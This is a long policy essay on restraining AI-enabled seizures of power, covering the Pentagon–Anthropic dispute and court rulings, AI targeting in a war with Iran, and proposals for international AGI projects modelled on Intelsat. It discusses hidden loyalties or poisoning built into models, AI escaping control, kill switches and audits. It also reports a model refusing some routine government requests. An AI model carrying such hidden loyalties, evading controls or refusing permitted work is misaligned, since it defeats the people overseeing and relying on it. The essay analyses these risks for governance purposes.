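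On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would either label Anthropic a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

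The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as War six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Some agencies cut off Claude that day. The department completed the formal paperwork on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

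### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used two different laws.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A provision from 2010 about sabotage by an "adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: the judge temporarily blocked the measures | 8 April: the judges refused to suspend the label |
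| Main ruling | 27 August: the measures were illegal | 25 September: the label was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Further challenge | The government appealed the March order | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the 2010 law gave Hegseth no power to order the wider boycott. The government first claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But once the military has a copy of Claude on its systems, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, although the department tests each new model before using it.

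Lin's final order permanently blocks the measures but lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute thought she had underestimated the military's problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that the military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses.

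The judges in Washington were more willing to defer to the department. When they refused to suspend the label in April, they weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the department gets "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the case summary in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Trump appointees Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted they could second-guess Hegseth. Rao called the AI "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. The third judge, Karen Henderson, called the label "a spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

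Henderson lost the vote in September. Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work that the department considered necessary and the contract permitted (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic requested a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse expected the full court to take it, because that court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

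The courts did restrain the government in one important way. Within four weeks, a single judge stopped a boycott that the president and the defence secretary had ordered, and the agencies complied. Anthropic had estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A company that expects the courts to protect it in the same way can afford to refuse the next demand.

But the rulings protected Anthropic from punishment without protecting anyone from surveillance or autonomous weapons, because no judge had to decide whether the government may use AI for either. The Pentagon stopped using Claude and moved to other models, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth had told Amodei in February that the department's other suppliers had never raised such concerns. The military did lose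 some time because of Anthropic's refusal. In early March the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, but it was still finishing on 11 September, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

### AI in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The American military was using Maven, Palantir's software for helping analysts sort through intelligence. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

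One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

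Without those findings, outsiders can't tell whether an AI system proposed the school as a target or repeated an old record that a human analyst would also have trusted. They also don't know what the people who approved the strike saw. Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). His claim is plausible because Lin found that Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its models.

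The US military has confirmed that it used advanced AI tools in the war and says that humans make the final decisions, Fox News reported. That assurance doesn't show how closely they reviewed each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If hundreds of officers shared the work, each could have spent hours on a target, but a few officers could hardly have done more than approve a list.

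The strike is a hard test of accountability through elections. Americans voted for a new Congress in early November without knowing whether the data, the officers or the software were at fault. The new Congress can demand the findings when it meets in January 2027, ten months after the strikes began. To prevent another such mistake, legislators would need to know before a war starts how the military uses AI.

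### Could checks at home be enough?

The newest American arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, mostly restrains companies. AI companies signed it with Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" here means all AI, because an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use that term, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

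On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The commitments are voluntary. A good auditor might catch a chief executive who had hidden a loyalty in a model, but could do little about a president who misused a model that worked as intended.

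In June, Amodei proposed stronger limits on government. He has an obvious interest in them, since his company was in court against the government at the time, but each limit can still be judged by asking who would enforce it if the president did not want to obey it.

Amodei proposes making autonomous weapons subject to courts, legislation and senior officers as well as to the person giving the orders. A panel of lawyers or the courts could have an off switch, or designers could train the weapons to look for and respond to legitimate authority. He suggests that the two might be combined. An off switch would let judges stop an army without needing anyone in it to comply, which they have never been able to do.

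But the president's own engineers would maintain the weapons and might remove the switch. A switch that someone has to press is also easier to defeat than a permission that expires every few days unless an independent panel renews it. A president who arrested the panel could stop its members from pressing the switch but could not get the permission renewed. The military would object that an enemy could also disable the weapons by attacking the panel.

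Training weapons to recognise legitimate authority is even harder. In the Anthropic dispute, one federal court blocked a supply chain label while another left a nearly identical one in force. Lawyers could work out that both rulings applied because they concerned different laws. A robot given two such orders during a constitutional crisis would have to work this out itself, perhaps while the president insisted that neither court had jurisdiction.

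Amodei would also ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the country, including by the police. Congress could pass the ban and refuse to pay for domestic systems, and courts could hear challenges to their use. But the army would still have such weapons for foreign wars, and could bring them home. Even so, a total ban has an advantage over a more flexible rule, because everyone can immediately recognise a violation, such as an armed drone over the capital, without a legal opinion. That makes it easier for soldiers and officials to count on each other to refuse to take part.

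The third proposal is to stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk to get around limits on surveillance. Judges would have trouble enforcing this against the agencies, because people rarely sue over surveillance they don't know about. It would be easier to enforce against the sellers. If the law also made it a crime for a company to sell the data, a president who wanted to break the law would need help from firms that a later government could prosecute.

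Finally, Amodei wants anyone facing regulatory or legal action by the government to have AI at least as capable as any the government may use against them. This would be the easiest of the four to enforce in an ordinary trial, because the government needs the judge's approval to win, and the judge can refuse to continue until the defendant has equally capable AI. It would help much less when the government acts first and goes to court later. Anthropic had its own models and excellent lawyers, but agencies still cut off Claude within hours of Trump's order.

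Amodei wants checks on companies too. Outside experts would test the most capable models, and the government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. This would give officials the kind of power Thierer fears. Amodei would limit it to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that makes the other three worse. He also asks for protection against political favouritism but says little about how it would work. After the events of February, it is easy to imagine officials using a claim of unacceptable risk as a pretext to block a critic's model. A court could overturn the decision, but perhaps only after competitors had released something better.

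Forethought's coup report recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Having several suppliers would make it much harder for one company to build a secret loyalty into the whole army's AI, but it does less to restrain a president. The Pentagon had other suppliers in 2026, so it could drop the one that refused. Competition would protect citizens only if all the suppliers insisted on the same limits or Congress imposed those limits on all of them.

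The report also recommends audits for hidden loyalties, and rules requiring government AI to obey the law and not serve a political party. If the auditors report only to the president, they can protect the president from a disloyal company, but nobody else will learn if the president asks for an army loyal to the president personally. Forethought therefore wants Congress to have its own technical experts. They would need access to classified systems, and Congress would have to be willing to withhold money if the executive refused them access.

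The Forethought researchers admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while seizing power. They think some would survive because the leader couldn't remove them without help, such as terms of service that a company enforces through the technology itself. The Washington ruling makes this doubtful. Anthropic had only written terms, but the judges still let the Pentagon exclude the company because it might one day build its limits into Claude. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon will have a stronger reason to exclude a supplier that actually builds in such limits.

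The Pentagon's concern is also real. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some requests from the agency's staff until Anthropic fixed the problem. A similar refusal in a war could get people killed. But a model that never refuses an official will also obey one who is breaking the law. Congress could decide which refusals are acceptable and require every supplier to build them in, so that no company had to defend its own list against the president. If the president vetoed the law, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

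The researchers' best hope is that leaders will accept such rules before they know who will be able to abuse the AI. A party that expects to lose an election someday has a reason to limit what the winner can do. That reason weakens as AI improves, because a party in power may come to think it never has to lose.

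## Would several governments be harder to capture than one?

The main attraction of sharing control of powerful AI among several governments is that a president who controls the army, the courts and the civil service at home still can't dismiss another country's prime minister. Most of the people who might restrain a government live under its laws, and many of them work for it. A foreign government has its own soldiers, voters and reasons to object.

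### Why members might restrain each other

Hadshar and MacAskill argue that if several governments have meaningful control over an AGI project, the others can oppose a member that becomes more authoritarian. A companion note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), gives two reasons to expect countries to insist, before they join, on checks that let them resist such a member. Each country would fear that the others might use the project to disempower it. Also, few democratic leaders want to become autocrats, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random.

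In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill says that an AI constitution written by several countries is less likely to serve one head of state. The countries would write it before anyone knew which of them might turn authoritarian. A leader who later wanted the AI's personal loyalty would have to persuade other governments to change the text, or find a way around them.

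Each step of this argument could fail. Eight governments gain little by outvoting a ninth if the ninth holds the model weights and the computers. Fearful countries can secure checks only if they have something to bargain with. A country that expects the United States to build AGI alone might accept a seat with almost no power, because the alternative is no seat. Forethought therefore suggests that a small group of other democracies form a coalition first and then negotiate with the United States together. The median leader's good intentions matter only if votes are fairly equal, and in Forethought's plan the United States could decide most ordinary questions by itself.

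Even with better bargaining, governments' fear of each other would give them a reason to protect themselves, but not anyone else. The members could all agree to dictate terms to countries outside the project. Each government could also let the others use the AI to spy on their own citizens in exchange for being allowed to do the same. The argument for joint control is therefore much stronger when the danger is one leader trying to take over the project than when it is abuse that suits every member.

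### A worked example

A footnote to Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a version of the note posted on the forum LessWrong, contains a very simple model. In it, the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If *n* countries would have to cooperate to make the project autocratic, the chance that all of them have such leaders is 0.2ⁿ, which is 0.16% for four countries.

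This formula is correct only when the coalition has exactly *n* members. Suppose there are nine members and any four are enough to capture the project. There are 126 possible groups of four, and the chance that at least four of the nine leaders have authoritarian impulses is about 8.6%, more than fifty times the formula's answer. Adding members therefore doesn't make a project safer unless the number that must agree also rises.

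A slightly fuller example, with illustrative numbers, shows how much the risk depends on the voting rule. Nine governments have one vote each, and six must agree before the project does anything important. Over some period, each government has a 10% chance of turning abusive, meaning it would vote to use the AI to seize or keep power illegitimately. With one government in charge, the risk would be 10%.

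If the nine governments turn independently, the probability that a particular six turn and the other three do not is 0.1⁶ × 0.9³. There are 84 ways to choose the six, so the probability that exactly six turn is about 0.0061%. Adding the cases in which seven, eight or nine turn brings the total to 0.0064%, or about 1 in 16,000.

If there is also a 2% chance that something turns all nine governments at once, the risk rises to about 2%, roughly 300 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from that common cause. If instead one member can use the AI without asking the others, the risk from that member alone is 10% again, however many other governments have votes. If every member has a complete copy of the weights and enough computers to run it, the risk is the chance that at least one of the nine turns, which is 61%, or about six times the risk with a single government.

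The same voting rule also blocks good decisions. Suppose the project has to halt a training run because testers have found a hidden loyalty, and each member has an 80% chance of supporting the halt. The table compares several voting rules.

| Members that must agree | Abuse, if members turn independently | Abuse, with a 2% common cause | Justified action passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 2.1% | 98% |
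| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 2.0% | 91% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 2.0% | 74% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.0000001% | 2.0% | 13% |

A unanimity rule looks very safe only when there is no common cause, as in the second column. If there is one, moving from six votes to nine barely changes the risk of abuse, while the chance of approving a justified action falls from 91% to 13%. Designers who want a safer project would do better to look for whatever could lead several governments to support abuse together than to keep raising the required vote.

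The 80% figure also assumes independence, which may make things look worse than they are. Governments that see the same test results will tend to reach the same conclusion, and if they shared inspectors, they could agree much more often than the table indicates. But no voting rule guarantees that they would agree quickly, and a halt that passes after three weeks of consultation could come too late.

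The default when a vote fails also matters. If training continues unless six members vote to stop it, four governments can keep a dangerous run going. If training stops unless six vote to continue, the same four can shut the project down. The second rule is safer unless a reckless rival is close behind.

Forethought acknowledges these drawbacks. An international project would probably be more bureaucratic than an American one, so it could fall behind competitors or make mistakes that let the AI escape control. Involving more governments would also make it harder to keep the weights secret. But countries that pooled their money and chips might gain a larger lead, and could then pause for a few months at a dangerous point. Bureaucratic delays would matter less if the coalition were far enough ahead.

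### How likely is a democracy to turn?

The historical figure for rich, old democracies is much lower than 10%. In a statistical model published by Good Authority, a political science site, the yearly chance that American democracy would break down had fallen below 1 in 3,000 by 2016. The model's estimate for Chile in 1972, the year before Pinochet's coup, was 203 times higher, but still under 7%. *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023) also found that an American breakdown was extremely unlikely, and that the worldwide proportion of democracies was close to its all-time high.

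But a democracy can become much less democratic without breaking down. AFT's *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy* describes research that found long-established democracies were virtually immune to military coups in the twentieth century. Their age did little to protect them from erosion, the more recent pattern in which elected leaders gradually increase their own power. Income inequality consistently predicted erosion in more than 100 statistical models.

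The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which scores countries with the help of over 4,200 scholars and other experts, is more pessimistic. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, a status the country had held for more than 50 years. The report still counts it as an electoral democracy, with free and fair elections but weaker limits on the executive. The US score for the legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025. The overall US score fell by 24% in a year, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st of 179.

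V-Dem scores elections only in years with a national election, so it did not give American elections a new score in 2025. It called the 2026 midterms a critical test and expected the American score to fall further if the election ratings also declined.

None of these sources measures the risk that matters here. The historical models describe leaders who needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, which a leader with an AI workforce might not. V-Dem's scores cover censorship and weak legislatures, most of which falls far short of seizing power. A reader could reasonably use any figure from well under 1% to well over 10%. In the worked example, raising each government's risk from 10% to 20% raises the chance that six of nine turn independently almost fiftyfold, to 0.3%. That is still far below the 20% risk for a single government, so the case for several governments depends much less on getting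 this number right than on whether their risks are independent.

### What could turn several governments together?

Countries often move towards or away from democracy in waves. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were becoming substantially less democratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. The number becoming more democratic fell from 73 in 1992 to 18 in 2025. Such large swings would be very unlikely if each country changed for its own reasons.

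Forethought's plan has nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. V-Dem listed the United States and the United Kingdom as new cases of democratic decline in the same year. This is suggestive but not strong evidence of a common cause. V-Dem found ten new cases among 179 countries that year. If countries began to decline independently at that rate, there would be about a 9% chance of at least two of any nine doing so in the same year. The chance would be lower if stable, rich democracies normally begin to decline less often than other countries.

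Powerful AI could itself be a shared shock. If it put millions of people out of work in every member country within a few years, voters in several countries might turn to leaders who promised order. The members would also be using the same AI, so a flaw or hidden loyalty in it could mislead nine governments as easily as one, particularly if all nine asked it for advice on how to vote.

The members might also depend on one ally. Several of the nine rely on American military protection, and a president could threaten to withdraw it. Suppose the United States turns abusive with probability 10%, and can then get each of the other eight to go along with probability 50%. It needs five of them to reach six votes, and gets them about 36% of the time. The overall risk is then about 3.6%. That is several hundred times the risk when members act independently, but still much lower than the 10% risk of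 leaving the decision to Washington alone.

Leaders can also trade favours without anyone making a threat. One prime minister might want a rival's messages before an election, another might want help putting down protests, and each might agree not to ask about the other's request. Forethought's point about the median leader is less reassuring here, because ordinary politicians who would never join a coup might still accept a bargain that helped them stay in office. Such deals would be harder to hide if the AI had to record every sensitive request and show the record to opposition parties in all the member countries.

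If all the data centres are in one country, its soldiers can take them over regardless of the treaty. Forethought proposes putting half the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and each country would hold an encrypted part of the model weights. These measures are meant to guard against an American government seizing the project after it succeeds.

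Giving each government a shutdown switch and splitting the stored model weights among them would help, but the host country has advantages. Its engineers work in the building and might disconnect the switch. Unless the chips can hide the weights from whoever controls the building, splitting them in storage doesn't protect a running model, because the computers need all of the weights to run it. A switch that any of nine leaders can use alone also gives each of them a veto. If each leader had a 2% chance of misusing it in a given year, someone would shut down the project about one year in six. The members could require two or three governments to act together, but then the host could prevent a shutdown by intimidating fewer governments.

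### The case for democracies only

Hadshar and MacAskill want a coalition of democratic countries instead of a project run by every country. They consider this more feasible, since a global project would require the United States to give up a great deal of power. Campaigners who held out for a global project might end up with no shared project and an American government acting alone. A project under the United Nations could also stall in the Security Council.

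They then argue that expanding representation from a coalition to the whole world gains comparatively little. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only one more. The number of people represented matters to them because they want decisions to reflect many moral views. They also point out that most of the beings whose interests matter, including future people and animals, would have no vote whether a coalition or the whole world decided.

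Counting in orders of magnitude makes the omission look smaller than it is. The nine founding countries contain fewer than one in ten of the world's people, so the "one more" order of magnitude includes over 7 billion people. Moral diversity probably grows more slowly than population, but the people left out aren't a random sample. The nine countries are rich allies, four of them founded or shaped by British settlers, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Adding Brazil or Ghana would probably bring in more unfamiliar moral views than adding New Zealand did. V-Dem classifies Brazil and Ghana as electoral democracies, so a coalition could become much more diverse without admitting any autocracies.

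Their most controversial argument is that global control might increase the risk of authoritarianism. They write that in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

These figures don't match the original report. Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) gives 31% as the median for all 24 countries, not for a group of likely members, and it contains no 64% figure. Hadshar and MacAskill may have weighted the countries by population. In that case India, where 85% supported at least one of the two systems, would account for much of the 64%, and the second 31% could be a coincidence. The survey supports the weaker claim that such views are more common in middle-income countries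 than in rich ones. Support was 77% in Indonesia and 8% in Sweden.

Even this tells us little about how a government would vote in a coalition. Pew also asked people how to improve their democracy, and the share who suggested replacing it was highest in Greece, Israel and Spain, at 1%. In India, support for a strong leader existed alongside high reported satisfaction with democracy, according to the Daily Journal. Rich countries also have plenty of support for authoritarian rule, including from 38% of Americans under 30 and 47% of Britons with below-median incomes.

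V-Dem's count of governments is better evidence for the same conclusion. Nord and colleagues found 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's people living in autocracies. Autocratic governments would have a narrow majority if every country had one vote, and about three-quarters of the votes if they were weighted by population. Such a body would include more governments, but most of the people it claimed to represent could not vote their representative out.

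In the worked example, if three of the nine members were governments that would certainly support an abuse, only three of the remaining six would have to join them, and the chance of capture would rise from 0.006% to 1.6%. This assumes that autocrats help each other, but China's government would have strong reason to block an American president's attempt to take over the project, perhaps more reliably than an ally that depended on American protection. Forethought's premise that members fear domination by each other applies to autocracies as well. That fear would do less to protect Chinese or American citizens if the two governments agreed to leave each other's domestic uses of AI alone.

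A rule of democracies only would also be awkward to apply. Under V-Dem's current ratings, a coalition limited to liberal democracies would exclude the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. All nine countries could join if it required only free and fair elections, but then a member could weaken its courts and legislature for years without losing its seat. Forethought's founding list instead combines countries that already share intelligence with countries that supply essential parts of the chip industry. It leaves out Taiwan, a liberal democracy that makes advanced chips, because Forethought hopes this will make China more willing to join later.

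### Amodei's coalition

In the June 2026 essay that also proposed limits on government, Amodei called for democracies to form a global coalition around AI. Its members would freely share chips and the equipment for making them, and work together to deny both to adversaries. They would use compatible safety tests, help each other's police and intelligence agencies stop terrorists from misusing AI, and spread AI's benefits through trade and faster approval of new medicines. They would also defend each other with AI by producing enough drones and cyberdefences and sharing intelligence.

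Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home like the ones Amodei recommends for the United States. The coalition would start with countries that already have similar values and gradually admit others that met its standards. Amodei wants the advantages of joining and the disadvantages of staying out to grow until, ideally, the whole world joins.

In *2028* (2026), published a month earlier, Anthropic explains why it wants democracies to be ahead in AI. It expects the political system in which the best AI is built to shape the rules for using it, and worries that authoritarian governments would use it to automate repression. It thinks tighter chip controls could help secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and that safety talks with China would go best with such a lead. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these controls, since they hold back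 its Chinese competitors.

This is a much looser arrangement than a joint project. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so no group of governments would vote on which AI an American company trained or how an American president used it. In the worked example's terms, each government with its own powerful AI could still decide alone. The threat of losing access to chips would be the coalition's main protection against abuse.

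That threat could be serious for most members. It could even restrain the United States, because American chip production depends on companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. But Amodei doesn't say who would decide that a member had broken the rule against repression, or whether the others would then have to stop supplying it. If that member were the United States, the others would be deciding whether to cut off the country whose army protects many of them. Without an agreed procedure, the rule would probably be much easier to enforce against a small member than against the one with the most powerful AI.

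A large lead could also frighten countries outside the coalition. Hadshar and MacAskill warn that a country facing possible domination might steal model weights, neglect safety in order to catch up, or attack data centres. They therefore want outsiders to receive major benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Such promises are hard to make credible if the coalition also makes life outside it as unattractive as possible.

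### Ryan's case for wider membership

Ryan (2026) replied to Amodei within days in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an article for the Toda Peace Institute. Ryan welcomed the proposal that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but thought the international part contradicted Amodei's own account of the danger. A biological weapon designed with AI, or an AI that escaped human control, would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition.

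Ryan thinks a closed coalition would struggle to verify that countries keep their promises and to be seen as legitimate. Inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, including in countries the coalition doesn't trust, and countries are less likely to obey rules they had no part in writing. Ryan notes that the nuclear treaties and inspection system included rivals as well as friends. Ryan admits that verification is hard for biological and cyber weapons, but considers this a reason to start designing it early.

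The arguments from verification and legitimacy call for different new members. For verification, the most important missing member is China, which according to Anthropic is the only country besides the United States with well-resourced, highly talented laboratories pursuing the most capable AI. A hundred countries with no large data centres would add few sites to inspect. They matter much more for legitimacy, because they would live with the consequences and could refuse to cooperate with rules about chips, data or suspected weapons laboratories.

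Ryan's argument also doesn't require every government to share control of the AI itself. Inspectors can check a nuclear plant without deciding how the country uses its electricity. A small group of democracies could in principle decide what the most powerful AI does, while a much wider body inspected everyone's laboratories, including the democracies' own. This would answer much of Ryan's objection without giving autocratic governments a vote on the model specification.

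Ryan wants a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any single coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them. The coalition would then need outsiders' permission for some of its most important decisions. That would be the best protection outsiders could have against a group of democracies that all agreed to dominate them, and the coalition's members would probably resist it for the same reason. Inspection without any power to restrict would meet only part of Ryan's demand. Outsiders would learn what the coalition was building, but they would have to rely on diplomacy or threats to do anything about it.

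### What say would poorer countries have?

Ryan points out that developing countries appear only once in Amodei's plan, as recipients of benefits, though they are among the most exposed to the risks. Many have hospitals that could not cope with a sudden epidemic, weak protection against hacking, and economies that rely on a few digital platforms. Ryan wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central role in writing the standards for testing and reporting, and proposes that the UN General Assembly start work on verification before the next big advance in AI.

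Under Forethought's plan, poorer countries would have a clearer claim to money than to power. If a country outside the project did not attack members or train frontier models without permission, it would receive a share of the profits, paid access to some of the AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. But the draft treaty lists influence over the project's decisions as a benefit only for members.

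Any country could apply to join, but its votes would depend on how much it invested, and only countries that contributed more than 1% of the total would sit on the board. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the members had to raise that much, a seat would cost over $10 billion, roughly Malawi's annual GDP. Malawi is an electoral democracy, but it would be too poor to get a seat.

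Giving every country an equal vote would solve that problem but overrepresent people in small countries. Hadshar and MacAskill calculate that around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. A compromise would be to give poorer democracies votes they didn't have to buy, through shared seats like those on the board of the International Monetary Fund. Three or four such seats would not let them run the project, but if decisions needed six of nine votes, four votes could block a decision that all the rich members wanted.

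## How would a joint project take decisions?

A joint AI project probably wouldn't give its members equal votes, because the United States would pay for most of it and expect most of the control. The most detailed design so far, which William MacAskill published through Forethought in January 2026, gives the United States more than half the votes but is meant to limit what the country can do with them.

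MacAskill calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI". The United States and its allies set up Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, in 1964 to jointly own and run a worldwide satellite network. Its satellites covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). MacAskill and Rose Hadshar think Intelsat usefully adds to the usual models, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because they expect people to use AGI mainly for business and only secondarily for war or science. They accept that AGI will matter more to armies than satellites did.

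### How Intelsat voted in 1964

Intelsat began under interim agreements that listed nineteen members. Each member's quota was the percentage of the costs it paid, its share in the ownership of the satellites and its number of votes. The negotiators based the quotas on how much each country was expected to use the system, which they estimated from its international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American quota because of places such as Hawaii and Guam.

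Forethought reports that the American share was 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, but these figures are inconsistent. New members could take up to 17% of the votes, and the original members' quotas shrank in proportion to make room for them, which would have cut a 60.1% share to 49.9%. The American quota is 61.0% in the agreement itself, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), so Forethought's figure probably has two digits swapped. With 61.0%, the nineteen quotas add up to exactly 100%, and the lowest the American share could go by this route is 50.6%.

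Ordinary decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could take them alone. For fourteen other kinds of decision, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5. These included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, the charges for using the system and the committee's own rules of procedure. The United States had 61 votes, so these decisions needed 73.5. The other eighteen members had 39 votes between them, so they could pass nothing without the United States, and it needed nearly a third of their votes to pass any of the fourteen.

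| Members | Votes in 1964 | Votes if newcomers took the full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Europeans | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Australia, Canada and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| New members | 0 | 17.0 |

At first, a united Europe could block any of the fourteen kinds of decision, because the Americans needed 12.5 extra votes and Australia, Canada and Japan had only 8.5 between them. But if the committee had not agreed after sixty days on the satellites for the first global network, or on particular budgets, contracts or launches for the early phases, the Americans needed only 8.5 extra votes, which those three countries could supply. The United States had insisted on bringing them into the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans. On these matters, Europe could delay the Americans for two months but could stop them only by winning over one of the three.

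The thresholds stayed fixed while the quotas shrank. If newcomers took all 17 votes available to them, the United States could get the 12.5 votes it needed from the new members alone. Europe would then be unable to block decisions, even though the American share had fallen by ten points. Adding members dilutes the largest member's votes but also gives it more potential partners. An AI project that admits many small countries could have the same problem, particularly if some of them depend on American aid or protection.

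The committee had to try for unanimity before holding a formal vote. Votes were rare, and Forethought reports that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. This is weaker evidence that members really agreed than it may seem, because members who know they would lose a vote have good reason to accept a concession and go along.

### The company that ran the satellites

The American member of Intelsat was a company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), which Congress had created in 1962. Half its shares went to telecommunications companies and half to the general public, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. COMSAT cast the American vote and also managed the system for the other members. It drew up the budgets, recommended which satellites to build and selected most of the contractors.

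This gave the Americans influence beyond their votes. A French or Japanese representative who disliked COMSAT's choice of satellite had to argue against the people who had compared the options. The agreements gave the other members some help. The committee had to approve contracts above $500,000, and COMSAT's pay as manager was one of the fourteen matters that needed 12.5 votes from other members. Committee members could inspect the accounts, and COMSAT had to give them the information they needed to do their job. Members could also nominate technicians to help assess the designs, though COMSAT had to approve those the committee selected.

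An AI project would have a bigger problem of this kind. MacAskill wants it to hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. Their engineers would know far more about a model than any government on the board, and a loyalty hidden in a model is much harder to spot than an overpriced satellite. All three companies he names have American owners, so the United States could also pressure the contractor outside the boardroom. The draft treaty makes the choice of contractor a major decision but gives members no right to inspect the contractor's work. A government that can vote on a model specification but can't send its own experts to test the model has to take the contractor's word that the model follows it. Copying Intelsat's rules on information and technicians would be an easy improvement.

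### The settlement of 1973

Intelsat's members had promised to replace the interim agreements with permanent ones, which took effect in February 1973. Under the text in the United Nations treaty series, a member's votes still depended on its use of the system, but no governor on the new board could cast more than 40% of the total vote. Any votes above that limit were divided equally among the other governors. If one of twenty governors was entitled to 52% of the votes, the other nineteen would each gain about 0.6 of a percentage point. This equal division helped small members most relative to their size, since it would increase a 1% share by more than half but a 10% share by only about 6%.

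A substantial decision needed the approval of either at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of how many votes they held. The board was meant to have about twenty governors, so the second route usually required seventeen.

With 40% of the vote, the United States could still block the first route, because the others had only 60%. But it could block the second only if at least three other governors joined it. Within nine years of founding Intelsat, the United States had given up both the power to decide alone and a guaranteed veto.

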